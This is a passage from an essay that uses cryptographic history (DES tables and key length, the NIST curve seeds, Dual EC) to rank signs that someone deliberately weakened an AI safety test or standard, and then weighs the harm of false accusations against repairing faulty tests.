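IBM's rules made such patterns rare. For any input difference, 32 pairs of inputs are possible, and no more than eight could produce the same output difference, so a pattern has at most a one-in-four chance of getting through each table it affects. Other rules ensured that it would affect at least 1.6 tables per round on average. An attacker needs the pattern to hold for about 12 rounds, which involves at least 19 tables. On a simplified calculation, this happens at most once in 4^19 attempts, or about once in 275 billion.

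Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two academic cryptographers, rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990. They estimated that breaking DES with it would take about 160 trillion chosen messages, which made the attack impractical. Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own design, but this independent work supports him, because the tables resisted the attack much better than random ones would have.

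The designers had kept quiet after discussions with NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed a technique for attacking many other ciphers. Outsiders could not tell this secrecy from an attempt to hide a trapdoor.

People involved disagree about how much NSA contributed to the tables. Alan Konheim of IBM recalled that the team sent them to Washington and "they came back and were all different". His colleague Walter Tuchman insisted that NSA "did not dictate a single wire". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that NSA had indirectly assisted with the tables but hadn't tampered with the design.

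The committee also found that NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency had wanted 48 bits, and the two sides compromised on 56. In January 1999 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a network of volunteers found a DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes by trying keys one after another.

Outsiders could identify the harmful change, the short key, by arithmetic. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, pioneers of public-key cryptography, argued in 1977 that an attacker could break DES by trying every key, and they were right without knowing anything about NSA's motives. The short key is an awkward example of deliberate weakening because, although NSA did want a weaker cipher, anyone could work out how many keys there were, so DES was no weaker than it appeared.

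### The seeds of the NIST curves

The NSA also supplied the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves without explaining them. According to Anthropic, the usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the wording. That story was wrong, but nothing suggests that anyone made it up to deceive people. People can give a false explanation by mistake, especially decades later.

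*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the real method used to generate the seeds, which Anthropic's researchers found. A program gave the current time to an ordinary random number generator, then took 20 bytes at a time as a seed and rejected those that didn't produce a valid curve. For the curve called P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the program's 1,842nd attempt. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program to check this, and a match on 20 bytes is far too unlikely to be a coincidence.

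The discovery also limits how much anyone could have manipulated the curves. If NSA could pretend that the clock showed any second in 1997 or 1998, and could pick any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have about 63 million × 16, or a billion, choices. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to aim for a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it needed about a trillion times as many choices. Valsorda concludes that the findings completely rule out that method.

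A billion choices would still be enough to find a weakness that affects one curve in a million. But Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that NSA was unlikely to have exploited a weakness that public researchers had missed for so long. The program also produced about twice as many valid seeds as NSA published, and nobody knows why NSA skipped the others. Valsorda suggests a bug as one possible reason, and his allowance of 16 curves was meant to cover any explanation.

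Nobody has publicly identified a planted weakness in these curves. It would be unwise to offer a broader assurance, because Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December, without naming the algorithms, that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. A weakness found in NIST's curves but not in similar ones would be evidence against whoever chose NIST's seeds, whereas a weakness in elliptic curves generally would not.

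### Ranking the signs

The ranking below applies the same reasoning to the signs outsiders can look for in an AI test or standard. The weights are judgements, because nobody has measured the likelihood ratios.

| Sign | What else could explain it | Weight as evidence of deliberate weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority bans or penalises a safer alternative | A need for compatibility | Strong |
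| The makers refuse a cheap repair for a flaw they know about | Honest doubt that the flaw matters | Strong |
| A company loosens a rule just after missing it | The rule was impractical | Moderate |
| Editors dismiss a technical objection without answering it | Overwork or a deadline | Moderate |
| A funder or designer hides its role | Commercial secrecy | Weak, though it suggests self-interest |
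| A developer publishes only the best of many private results | Competition for a high ranking | Weak, though it suggests self-interest |
| Models do much better on this test than on similar ones | Leaked questions, or real skill in the subject | Weak |
| The questions miss the risk | The makers had another purpose in mind | Weak |
| An author works for a company that must pass | Companies employ many of the experts | Very weak |
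| A number, seed or prompt has no explanation | Lost records | Very weak |

Bans on choosing different constants rank highest as evidence of intent, because a designer who thinks their constants are sound loses almost nothing when a cautious user picks others. Dual EC had two such obstacles, the order to Johnson and the certification rule that required NSA's points. The order is better evidence of intent, because careless editing could explain the rule.

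A refusal to repair a flaw is strong evidence of deliberate weakening only if the makers knew about the flaw and had the means to fix it. NSA met both conditions when it answered that Dual EC's biased output needed no repair. The four makers' failure to update their benchmarks is weaker evidence, because nobody had shown them a particular flaw and offered an easy fix.

Fixing a reported flaw quickly counts in the makers' favour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of honest makers fix a reported flaw within a few months, but only 20% of saboteurs do. The likelihood ratio is one third, so a fix lowers a 5% suspicion of sabotage to 1.7%. A clever saboteur might fix the flaws that outsiders find and keep the rest, so a fix should lower suspicion only modestly.

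An author's stake in a test or standard is very weak evidence of sabotage but a good reason to check for capture, meaning that the author's employer influenced the result. Drafts and comments can show whether this happened, even when nobody can establish a motive.

### Has anyone weakened an AI safety test on purpose?

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that anyone deliberately weakened an AI safety benchmark or standard. Some of the best-known disputes don't involve a weakened test. In the dispute over Llama 4's Chatbot Arena results, Meta had changed the model rather than the test. The FrontierMath dispute was about an undisclosed funder. Anthropic did loosen parts of its safety framework, but it did so openly.

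Self-interest explains all three cases at least as well as sabotage does. Anthropic's is the hardest to classify, because a company can weaken a policy openly and still time the change to avoid a duty. But if the company plainly promises less in the new version, the policy doesn't look stronger than it is, at least to people who read that version.

The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring. In 2012, a year before the leaks about Dual EC, nobody had proved that the standard was sabotaged either. AI companies' private records are at least as hard to obtain as NIST's were, and most of the tests are only a few years old.

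### False accusations, and repairs without a culprit

In the invented example, 62 standards had both missing minutes and ignored objections, from separate causes. A critic who accused the people behind all 62 would be wrong 38 times and miss 26 of the 50 saboteurs.

Mistaken suspicion harms the public as well as the accused. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writes that doubt about the NIST seeds "chips away at trust". Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged confidence in sound systems, which is partly why he offered a prize for finding the seeds' origin. He now recommends NIST's curves over Curve25519, the rival design that many people adopted because its constants were better explained.

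In AI, false accusations could also drive away people whom outsiders need. Many benchmark makers already have little reason to maintain their work, and an accusation of sabotage would give them even less. It could also make them less willing to share logs and early drafts that might clear them. Shumow and Ferguson avoided this problem in 2007 by presenting their proof without accusing NIST.

Outsiders can justify correcting a captured or faulty test by showing that it protects too little, whatever the motive behind it. They can often do this from published material. If a system passes a safety test while failing four in ten of the hard questions, the test needs more hard questions. ISO took a similar approach when it dropped the Simon and Speck ciphers without deciding whether the NSA had hidden anything in them.

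Motive still affects how large the repair should be. If a question is flawed because of an honest mistake, replacing that question may be enough. If somebody planted the flaw, the rest of the test and that person's other work need checking, and somebody else should write the replacement. Fining or dismissing someone also requires much stronger evidence than revising the test does.

Outsiders can ask for an independent editor to fix a test whenever its original author has a stake in the result. This would deal with part of the problem without accusing anyone, and guard against both sabotage and bias in the fix. But someone would have to pay the editor, and that would cost more than letting the author fix the test.
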